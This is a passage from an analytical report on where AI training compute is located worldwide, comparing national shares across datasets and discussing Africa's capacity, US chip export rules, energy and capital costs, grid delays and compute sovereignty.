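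A fixed threshold also becomes easier to meet each year. As cloud companies replace old chips and new ones reach more places, more countries will pass the A100 threshold, even if the gap between them and the United States stays the same or grows. A map based on a fixed threshold shows how far a given capability has spread. Governments that want to know where the next frontier model could be trained need a map whose threshold rises with each chip generation, because it shows which countries are keeping up.

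An H100 bar would exclude some chips used to train advanced models, because developers can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Google trained Gemini Ultra, one of the most advanced models of late 2023, on a large number of its TPU v4 chips, each slightly slower than an A100 by the measure in the table above.

The 2023 US executive order avoided this difficulty by setting its threshold for reporting a cluster at 10^20 operations per second, regardless of chip model. At the speeds above, a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s to reach it. This defines training compute better, but outsiders can't apply it to the public cloud because the companies don't publish the size of their clusters.

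For a count that has to rely on chip models, the H100 and its equivalents are the most defensible threshold for frontier training in late 2026, with the A100 in a separate category for training smaller AI models. Researchers should also publish the results for each chip, as the first census did, so that readers who disagree with the threshold can choose another and redraw the map.

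## How much compute does each country have?

The number of cloud regions in a country doesn't show how much compute it has, because the count ignores how many chips each region holds and leaves out private clusters. The 2025 census counted 27 regions with accelerators in the European Union and 26 in the United States, although their computing power is far from equal.

Without chip numbers from the companies, researchers have to estimate computing power in other ways. Some add up the systems that owners announce, some estimate chips from sales figures, and some use a rough substitute such as electricity use or the number of servers. The estimates differ widely, mostly because the methods measure different things.

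### Adding up the announced systems

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025, along with some older ones. It defines an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it opened. Systems count regardless of owner, including private clusters and government machines as well as commercial clouds.

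In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing performance in this dataset and China about 15 per cent. The American systems had a combined peak speed of 9.1 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, the Chinese systems 1.9 × 10^20 and those in the European Union 5.6 × 10^19. Pilz and colleagues also give the totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the EU 50,000.

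The American lead over China is therefore about five to one in the first set of figures and nearly eight to one in the second. The conversion to H100-equivalents uses the least precise arithmetic that each chip supports, down to 8 bits. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and many of the chips in Chinese systems presumably have no such mode. (The paper's text puts the lead at "almost 9 times", which fits neither set.)

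The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and covers it unevenly. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes 43 per cent of Meta's capacity, 20 per cent of Microsoft's, 10 per cent of Amazon's and none of Apple's. They found less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs, which probably makes the American share too low, and about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which makes the Chinese share too low. Governments are more open about their machines than companies, so the dataset may overstate the shares of countries that rely on public supercomputers.

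Because the dataset covers so little, one large system can move the totals. Colossus, a private cluster owned by the American company xAI, had 200,000 Nvidia chips in March 2025 and accounted for more than a fifth of the American performance in the dataset. But removing it would lower the American share only from 75 to about 70 per cent. The Chinese share is less certain. It reached about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 before falling, and Pilz and colleagues don't know whether that rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

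### A fifth of the regions, three-quarters of the performance

The United States had 20 per cent of the accelerator-equipped cloud regions in the 2025 census and 75 per cent of the supercomputer performance in a dataset from the same year. The EU had 20 per cent of the regions and roughly 5 per cent of the performance, while China had 17 per cent of the regions and 15 per cent of the performance.

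Differences in the size of cloud regions explain much of this. If all the world's compute were in those 132 regions, the average American region would need twelve times as much compute as the average region elsewhere for the United States to have a 75 per cent share. The experts interviewed for the first census had expected American regions to be larger.

Private clusters explain some of the rest. Colossus and the clusters that Meta builds for itself aren't in any cloud region, and most of the companies building on this scale are American. Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, though that share includes cloud providers as well as owners of private clusters. Some of the compute that American developers rent is also missing from the censuses, because OpenAI gets much of its capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave,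 which neither census covered.

The two studies also have very different thresholds for inclusion. By March 2025 a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s to qualify as an AI supercomputer, while a cloud region needed only one rentable accelerator to be counted in the census. Many countries are in the census because of small groups of chips that would not appear in the supercomputer dataset.

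The 80 to 90 per cent of capacity that Pilz and colleagues missed is very unlikely to explain the gap. For the true American share to be as low as 20 per cent, the United States would have to host only 6 to 14 per cent of that capacity, much of which belongs to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The 75 per cent figure is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the American share is well above half.

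The 2025 census found training chips in 24 countries, which make up the Compute North. Each of these countries could set rules for the cloud regions on its territory, but most of the machines large enough for frontier training were in one of them.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, bases its estimates on chip sales instead of sites. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives figures for the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to some five million H100s, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers.

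According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI arrives at these figures by first estimating how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips among buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among companies. It checks the results against what each company spends on equipment. It assigns TPUs to Google, Amazon's custom chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers.

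The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s entered the country this way in 2024. Adding that many would raise China's share by about half a percentage point, so smuggling would have to be many times larger to change the share substantially.

The Chinese share here is a third of the share in Pilz and colleagues' supercomputer dataset, and several differences could explain the gap. The new figure dates from nine months later, in a period when official Nvidia sales to China paused and American companies bought chips at record rates. It counts only the leading chips of recent years, while the supercomputer dataset also includes older machines. It also measures ownership, so a foreign company's chips in China would not count as Chinese.

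Ownership data are therefore a limited guide to which states host the chips, since an American company's chips may be in Ireland or Singapore. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies operated 87 AI hubs worldwide in the 2025 census, but only 26 of the census's accelerator regions were in the United States. The ownership data do show that companies outside the five hyperscalers and China own less than a quarter of the total, and that share includes other American firms such as xAI.

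### Servers, data centres and public machines

The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, compares countries by income group. High-income countries hosted 86 per cent of the systems on the TOP500 list in June 2025, and those systems accounted for 97 per cent of the list's total performance. Middle-income countries other than China and India hosted 3 per cent of the systems, with 1 per cent of the performance, though they have 48 per cent of the world's population. Low-income countries hosted no systems on the list.

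The chapter's other indicators are less closely related to AI. Secure internet servers mostly run websites, and high-income countries had 91 per cent of them in 2024. Co-location data centres rent out space and power to companies that bring their own machines, so a country can have a fair amount of co-location capacity without any AI training chips. High-income countries had 77 per cent of this capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries 18 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 5 per cent and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent.

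The TOP500 can be a misleading measure of a country's compute. The World Bank reports that China has 2 per cent of the list's total performance, but says this figure is probably too low. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and Pilz and colleagues note that China stopped submitting new ones in 2022.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, counts data centres of every kind. The United States had 5,427 in 2025, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. The report warns that these counts ignore size and computing capacity, so China's place below the United Kingdom does not mean it has less compute. One of the chapter's summary points nevertheless cites the 5,427 as evidence that the United States leads in "AI data centers".

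In its policy chapter, Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's data to count AI supercomputers that governments own or partly fund. By 2025 China had 85, Europe and Central Asia 44, North America 41, and the rest of East Asia and the Pacific 27. Latin America had eight, the Middle East and North Africa three, and South Asia two. Governments have the most direct control over these machines, and the United States does not lead in their number. But the public sector owned only about 15 per cent of the total performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

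The table shows how much the American and Chinese shares depend on the measure.

| What is in the count | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cloud regions with accelerators (second census) | 2025 | 20% | 17% |
| Co-location data centres, by number (World Bank) | June 2025 | 26% | 11% |
| Co-location data centres, by power (World Bank) | June 2025 | nearly 40% | 7% |
| Secure internet servers (World Bank) | 2024 | 50% | 1% |
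| TOP500 performance (World Bank) | June 2025 | about 50% | 2% |
| AI supercomputer performance (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI computing power by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | over 70%, five companies only | just over 5% |

The American share tends to be larger in measures more closely tied to AI training. The supercomputer dataset is the best of these measures for showing which states host training compute, because it is the only one that records both where a machine is and how fast it can train a model.

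### Africa's share

*Let’s Talk About Africa and AI Compute* (reamby, 2026), a personal Substack post, reports a disagreement over a claim it attributes to the AI Index, that Africa has "no data centres". The post doesn't specify where the claim appears, and the index's section on data centres contains no such sentence. That section's world map has a category for countries with "No available data", and the index's chart of public supercomputers has no line for sub-Saharan Africa. The claim may have come from someone reading missing data as zero, but this is a guess.

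Taken literally, the claim is false. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026), in *Take the Train*, report that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Huawei and IBM have data-centre facilities in South Africa, and that Africa has up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries. The 2025 census also found accelerators for rent in South Africa.

Few of those supercomputers are much use for AI. Manouan and colleagues describe five systems with GPUs. Tunisia has eight A100s, and Morocco's Toubkal has about 20 A100s and 12 H100s. South Africa's Lengau has 36 V100s, Senegal's Taouey has 48, and a machine in Côte d'Ivoire has 24 K80s, a much older chip. Together, these chips equal about 31 H100s at the 16-bit speeds given earlier for each type, while Colossus had 200,000.

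(Counting chips is safer here than using the performance figures in *Take the Train*, which seem to mix different kinds of arithmetic. The paper lists Taouey at 0.54 petaFLOPS, but 48 V100s have a peak speed of about 6 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison with Nvidia's newest systems therefore makes the African machines look even further behind than they are.)

Much larger projects are planned. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. Developers in Uganda want to build a 100-megawatt site beside a hydroelectric dam and open the first part in the second half of 2026. Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but reamby writes that the deal stalled when the government would not guarantee to buy as much capacity as the companies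 wanted.

Published estimates of Africa's share of the world's compute are around 1 per cent or lower, but they measure different things. The South African outlet ITWeb reports that Africa has 360 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, less than 1 per cent of the world's, with another 238 megawatts under construction. reamby calculates a share of 0.6 per cent from the same 360 megawatts. The World Bank puts sub-Saharan Africa at 1 per cent of co-location capacity. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* puts Africa's share at about 0.3 per cent of public cloud use and 0.2 per cent of AI compute.

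ITWeb gives the world's active capacity as 5.5 gigawatts, which would make Africa's share 6.5 per cent. That total must be wrong or describe something narrower, because Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres alone had 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Africa would have only 1.2 per cent of Stanford HAI's total even if all its data centres did only AI work.

The estimate of 0.2 per cent for AI compute may be too high. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 0.2 per cent of that is about 34,000. The public machines account for 31 of these, and Cassava's whole plan would add perhaps 12,000 if its chips are about as fast as H100s. The rest would have to be in commercial data centres, mostly in South Africa, where companies don't publish chip numbers. The world total is probably also higher than 17.1 million. The underlying chart shows growth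 of 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 and only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests the fourth-quarter data were incomplete. Epoch AI's later figures for Google also imply a total of about 20 million.

Africa has data centres but few training chips, and its share of AI compute is probably a few tenths of a per cent at most. Current spending is unlikely to change that soon. According to the Nigerian site TechEconomy, hyperscalers and other technology investors have recently committed $2.5 billion to $4 billion to the continent's data centres, compared with about $7 billion for the hardware in Colossus alone.

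### Could another country host a frontier training run?

The answer depends on what counts as a frontier training run, and developers no longer publish enough to settle that. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing how long they train their most demanding models. The bar could be 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI. A stricter bar would be the largest run that the biggest existing cluster could do. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to June 2026 and projected that a leading system would have the computing power of 500,000 H100s, need 600 megawatts and use hardware worth $14 billion. They describe these projections as rough.

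When the dataset ended in March 2025, the known machines outside the United States and China were far smaller. The reported shares imply that all recorded systems in other countries together ran at about 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second, little more than half the speed of Colossus.

Newer sites are larger. JUPITER, a public European supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. OpenAI has announced partnerships for large data centres in several countries, including the United Kingdom, Norway, India and the United Arab Emirates. It announced the Emirati site in May 2025 with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, the first 200 megawatts of which were due in 2026. At the efficiency that Pilz and colleagues project for that year, 200 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s.

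The table shows how much computation each of these could do in a 100-day training run, assuming, as before, that chips sustain 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| System | Peak speed (operations per second) | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| JUPITER | 2.4 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^25 |
| All EU systems in the dataset, March 2025 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^26 |
| All systems in the dataset outside the US and China, March 2025 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^26 |
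| First stage of the Emirati site, as planned | 1.7 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^26 |
| Projected leading system, June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

At least one other country, Germany, meets the lower threshold. Its JUPITER supercomputer could perform 10^26 operations in about four months if its managers gave the whole machine to a single job, but they are unlikely to do that because many scientific users share it. JUPITER would need almost six years to match a 100-day run on the projected leading system.

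Probably no other country meets the stricter bar in 2026. The Emirati site would come closest of the systems in the table, with about a third of the projected leader's power, but only if its first stage opened on time and at full size. Pilz and colleagues also judged that most of the sovereign projects in France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were small compared with the leading American systems.

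This conclusion is tentative. The location data are a year and a half old, and the performance of the leading system doubles every nine months. A company could also have built a large cluster abroad without announcing it, and developers may not need the largest cluster to train a competitive model.

National totals could matter more than single sites if developers learn to spread training over long distances. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI GPT-4.5, across several supercomputers. Because their dataset has low coverage, they estimate that each country's true capacity is five to ten times what they recorded. The EU would then have had 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, enough to rival the projected leading system of 2026. But those chips belong to many owners in many countries, and no single government or company could commit them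 all to one training run.

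## Why is training compute concentrated, and what could spread it?

Lehdonvirta and colleagues offered four explanations, based partly on their interviews, for the pattern in their 2023 census, and these lead to different forecasts. Countries without training chips can expect to get them eventually if the American lead is only a matter of timing, but not if it comes from the economics of large clusters.

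The simplest explanation is that new chips take time to spread. Nvidia is based in the United States and has its strongest distribution networks there, so American data centres receive each new chip first. One interviewee assumed that almost all GPUs went to North American regions first, but that Europe should have had significant clusters by the time of the interview. On this view, the gap between regions closes as chips spread and competitors such as AMD and Huawei add to the supply.

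Another explanation combines early demand with economies of scale. The first large group of companies and researchers to train large models was in the United States, so cloud companies put their most powerful chips there. Few customers do such work, so a provider wants "a few super units" rather than capacity spread everywhere, according to one interviewee. Expensive chips also have to be busy most of the time to pay for themselves, which is easier at a site that many customers share. When demand grew in other countries, developers there could send their training jobs to American regions with little loss of performance. This path dependence, in which an early advantage outlasts the conditions that created it, would keep training compute concentrated.

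The third explanation is export controls, which predicts that the location of training compute will depend on American policy. The controls explain why Chinese cloud regions had no H100s, but not why Brazil and Switzerland had only V100s, since they covered neither country at the time.

The last explanation is latency, the delay between a user's request and the response. A voice assistant becomes annoying if its server is too far away, and moving data over long distances costs money. No user is waiting for a response during a training run, so inference should spread towards users while training stays where it is.

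Training tolerates latency, so it could happen anywhere, and latency alone doesn't explain why it happens in the United States. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* (2023) used the same fact to argue that companies might train advanced models in the Global South, and that data-protection laws might force them to in countries such as India, whose data is too valuable to ignore. Latency contributes to concentration only if something else makes one large site better than several small ones, and economies of scale do that.

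Local laws may already have had some effect on where training compute is located. Japan, the United Kingdom and France each had as many A100 regions as V100 regions in 2023, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested that developers there might face legal or political obstacles to sending data to the United States.

### How the forecasts have held up

The 2023 country table shows how much more concentrated the newer chips were.

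| Chip | Launched | Countries with the chip | US share of regions with the chip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V100 | 2017 | 27 | 21% |
| A100 | 2020 | 17 | 38% |
| H100 | 2023 | 2 | 89% |

The oldest chip, the V100, had spread furthest, as it would if diffusion were slow. But economies of scale and latency would produce the same pattern, because by 2023 cloud companies were using V100s mainly for inference. A single census can't distinguish between these explanations, so later data are needed.

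The later counts suggest that chip models are spreading to more countries. The second census found training chips in 24 countries, compared with 17 in the first, but it also covered more companies and more kinds of chip.

Data on computing power support path dependence, since the United States still had about three-quarters of recorded AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea were in the Compute North in 2023, but none had a major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

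Both forecasts can be right. If a cloud company sends a few hundred new chips to each of its regions and a hundred thousand to Texas, more countries join the Compute North while the American share stays the same.

Costs show a similar split, rising for frontier models and falling for reproductions of older ones. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. On that trend, a large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. By 2026, however, less than ten million dollars was enough to train the equivalent of a model that had cost tens of millions in 2023. A determined state can therefore build older models even as frontier models become harder to build.

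Customers are concentrated too. According to the World Bank, high-income countries bought 84 per cent of American cloud computing exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 2 per cent, and low-income countries almost none. A cloud company has little commercial reason to build a large cluster for customers who buy so little, and many of those who buy more can use American clusters.

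The export-control forecast has been fairly accurate for China. The country's recorded share of supercomputer performance fell sharply after the controls began, but gaps in the data make the size of the fall uncertain.

The forecast that inference would spread has less support. The number of countries with any accelerators in the censuses rose only from 30 to 33, and three of the four South American hosts dropped out. Smaller companies may have done more to spread compute. In Computer Weekly's *AI's next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, Ilman Shazhaev describes new projects in India, Brazil, Africa and the United Arab Emirates, including more than 16,000 H100s run by Yotta, an Indian company that neither census covered. Shazhaev heads an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi and stands to gain from this trend, but even he expects large models to be trained at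 the largest sites for now.

### American chip rules for countries other than China

American export law measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold for requiring a licence is 4,800. An A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 5,000, while a V100's is about 2,000. The threshold therefore falls almost exactly where the first census divided North from South. Any country that needs licences must get American approval to join the Compute North with Nvidia chips.

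Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the October 2023 rules extended the chip licence requirement to 43 countries, including the Gulf states and the Central Asian republics, to stop China from obtaining chips through intermediaries.

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) lists 18 allies that the rule left generally unrestricted, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could not receive the chips.

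All other countries were in a middle tier, where each could import up to 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders and sales to specially approved companies didn't count toward this cap. At the speeds assumed earlier, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. But they would have only a tenth of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues projected for the leading system of June 2026.

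American cloud companies could win approval to build outside these caps, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The rule would have made part of the existing concentration a legal requirement.

The tiers roughly matched the compute divide. Of the 16 Compute North countries other than the United States, 11 were on the list of allies, three (Singapore, India and Israel) were in the middle tier, and two (China and Hong Kong) were shut out. All 13 Compute South countries except Taiwan were in the middle tier. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the government's argument that the rule would keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

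The caps never took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. As The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, this left the earlier system in place. Exports to about 40 countries needed a licence, as did exports anywhere to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Most other buyers could import as many chips as they could afford.

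Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that data centres in Southeast Asia increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers after the October 2022 controls. She cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Controls meant to limit China's compute therefore helped spread it to neighbouring countries.

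Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion to China too high there. In 2023, Singapore was in the Compute North and the other four were in the Compute South. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but have to file monthly reports. New training sites in these countries are therefore more likely to belong to American companies.

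Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for preapproved entities. Other law firms count only the five, probably because the UAE already needed licences.

The rule also applies to data centres in every other country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s, counted across linked sites) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The limit can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner later rents them to such a customer.

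WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, so a court might find that it needed new legislation to restrict it. The interim rule on remote access is open to comment until 19 January 2027, and its details may change. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, so no country now faces a general cap on chips. The new rule could still slow the spread of compute by making it harder for data centres in Southeast Asia to serve large Chinese customers.

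### Why cheap electricity is not enough

AI data centres use a lot of electricity, so cheap power could help a country attract them. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) tests this for the World Bank with a trade model of 85 countries. In the model, each country's cost of producing computing services depends on its electricity, hardware and data-centre buildings, and its capacity limits how much it can produce. Customers buy from wherever the delivered price is lowest.

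Latency and distrust can both raise the delivered price of compute above its production cost. Latency makes inference less valuable with distance, but doesn't affect the value of training. Buyers also add a "sovereignty premium" for their distrust of a particular foreign country, which differs for each pair of countries.

Lokshin finds that hardware accounts for about 90 per cent of the cost of computing. Chips cost much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent across countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give figures that make the 90 per cent plausible. They cite estimates that chips and other IT equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the initial investment, and assume that this equipment lasts four years while buildings and power systems last 15. If the investment is spread over those lifetimes, the equipment accounts for 90 to 94 per cent of its annual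 cost, excluding electricity.

Kyrgyzstan has the lowest production cost in the model, but it could easily lose that advantage if its operators pay more for capital. Lokshin estimates that paying ten percentage points more for capital than a hyperscaler from a rich country would add $0.29 to a local operator's cost per chip-hour. This is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers, which must therefore be about $0.07.

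Suppose Kyrgyzstan has the cheapest electricity of the twenty and a competitor has the most expensive. Per chip-hour, Kyrgyzstan saves $0.07 on power but pays $0.29 more for capital, a net $0.22 more. If the extra capital expense is proportional to the difference in the cost of capital, a difference of only 2.5 percentage points cancels the saving on power.

Distrust has a similar effect. If an hour of computing costs 100 to produce in Kyrgyzstan, it costs 112 to 120 in the most expensive country. A customer who adds a 20 per cent premium for the risk of using Kyrgyz data centres saves nothing by choosing them over those in any other country. A 5 per cent premium is enough to cancel the saving over a country whose costs are 5 per cent higher.

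Kyrgyzstan also has very little data-centre capacity for the chips. Lokshin puts its installed capacity at 5 megawatts, enough to power fewer than 4,000 H100s even if none of it went to cooling. If all of those chips trained one model at the speeds assumed earlier, they would take about two years to reach 10^26 operations.

This example assumes that the operator borrows locally, that electricity is unsubsidised, and that chips are available to everyone at the world price. A site owned by Microsoft would avoid most of the extra $0.29, and Kyrgyzstan is one of the countries that have needed American licences for chips since 2023.

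Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that some of the model's inputs are also judgements. He estimated data-centre capacity from industry figures and built an index of grid reliability partly from his own scores. World Bank staff checked that the code reproduces the results, but this check does not test whether the inputs are right.

The sovereignty premium is probably the model's least certain input. In the model, distrust between developing countries and buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all of the developing countries' exports. But few such exports exist yet, so there is little evidence of what discount would persuade buyers to accept the risk. The finding that production costs vary little is more certain, because it follows mainly from the price of chips.

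Investment supports Lokshin's broader point. Among developing countries, Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most foreign investment in data centres, although all three are in the middle of his cost ranking. Armenia shows that a small country can still obtain a large cluster, with 50,000 GPUs planned as part of a $4 billion project.

Central Asia has large projects too, but little is running yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan together have just over 4,700 racks of servers. A Chinese company plans a $3.5 billion GPU centre in the Uzbek region of Karakalpakstan, and the Saudi company DataVolt has committed more than €4.6 billion to data centres in Uzbekistan by 2030. The Times of Central Asia reports that the DataVolt site under construction in Karakalpakstan has a capacity of 12 megawatts.

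### Waiting for a power connection

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also conclude that the price of electricity is secondary, but they think the main obstacle is delay. They modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, mostly rich ones, and estimated its lifetime value, which is about $10 billion in the United States. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change to an American data centre | Loss of value |
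|---|---:|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20 per cent tariff on servers from Taiwan, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

A late opening is expensive because a site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month at first, and unsold chip-hours cannot be sold later. The one-year figure may be too low, since the same model estimates losses of $353 million for a six-month delay and $877 million for an 18-month delay.

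Getting from project approval to the first working chips takes an estimated 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the difference comes from the wait for a grid connection. Reported waits reach ten years in the Netherlands and seven in both Germany and northern Virginia, so the American lead doesn't come from a better grid.

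American developers avoid these queues by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. xAI's Colossus has turbines with a capacity of about 460 megawatts. This approach helps less as more companies compete for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it is sold out through 2028. On-site gas is also hard to scale up to sites that need several gigawatts.

Longer delays in the United States could therefore spread some compute to other countries. In the model, another year of delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India became a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. The Atlantic Council reports that investors are already looking to emerging markets because established hubs are short of power and land.

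These changes in rank may exaggerate how many projects would move. The UAE's lead over the United States is worth only 3.5 per cent of the data centre's value, while 5 per cent more revenue would add about 8.5 per cent. Many companies would probably stay in a slightly worse location if it had better access to customers. The paper also acknowledges that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training, and a country that can quickly connect a site that size may not have a spare gigawatt.

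The main obstacles differ between the two models partly because the models cover different investors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a hyperscaler that pays with its own cash, which removes the financing problem that makes Kyrgyzstan uncompetitive. Lokshin's financing estimate is for local companies that have to borrow. Faster grid connections would probably do the most to attract training compute to Germany or the United Kingdom. A poor country with spare power first needs cheaper capital and customers who trust it, and may also need an American export licence.

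### War in the Gulf

The Gulf states seemed the most likely places for training compute to spread, because they have cheap energy, state capital and governments that can issue permits quickly, but they have since become much riskier. AGSI, a research institute that studies the region, reports that Iran targeted AI infrastructure in the UAE after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's military has also threatened the OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the company's planned foreign sites described earlier.

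Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might affect the UAE's position. In their milder scenario, the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10 per cent and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the investment. This turns the UAE's 3.5 per cent advantage into a 1.7 per cent disadvantage. In a longer war, with the delay and extra costs doubled, the UAE falls 7.8 per cent behind the United States and drops to sixth place.

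Insurance could cost more than in either scenario. By one estimate, the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that buys a year of cover, insuring an entire site at that price would cost five times the premium in the worse scenario. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner could insure only part of a site. But chips make up most of the investment, and one attack could destroy many of them, so a company that can train its models anywhere has a strong reason to choose somewhere safer.

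## Does hosting a data centre give a state control over it?

A host state can enforce rules on AI only if it controls the data centres on its territory. The OECD assumes that host states have this control, but in most countries a foreign company runs the data centre and another foreign company designed its chips. Both companies have to obey their own governments as well as the host state.

### Location, provider and chip vendor

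Hawkins and colleagues designed the second census around this problem. They divided compute sovereignty into three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the accelerators. They examined the same 132 accelerator-equipped cloud regions at each level.

American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States and China hosted 48 regions between them, and the other 84 were elsewhere. American or Chinese companies therefore ran at least 78 of those 84, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the 27 regions in the European Union.

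The choice of companies partly explains this result, because the census left out providers from other parts of the world, such as India's Yotta. In a passage quoted by ITPro, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets.

Chip vendors are the most concentrated of all. Only the United States and China hosted accelerators from domestic vendors, according to Sherwood News. Even American vendors depend on factories in Taiwan for most of their chips.

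The table places four countries on the three levels, counting only the companies in the census.

| Country | Hosts accelerators | Has a domestic provider | Has a domestic chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, 26 regions | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes, 22 regions | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes, OVHcloud | No |
| India | Yes, at least five regions | No | No |

The paper found that only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" had domestic providers running accelerators at home. France is probably one of them. But American or Chinese companies also rent out accelerators there, so the French government would deal with a domestic company at some sites and a foreign one at others.

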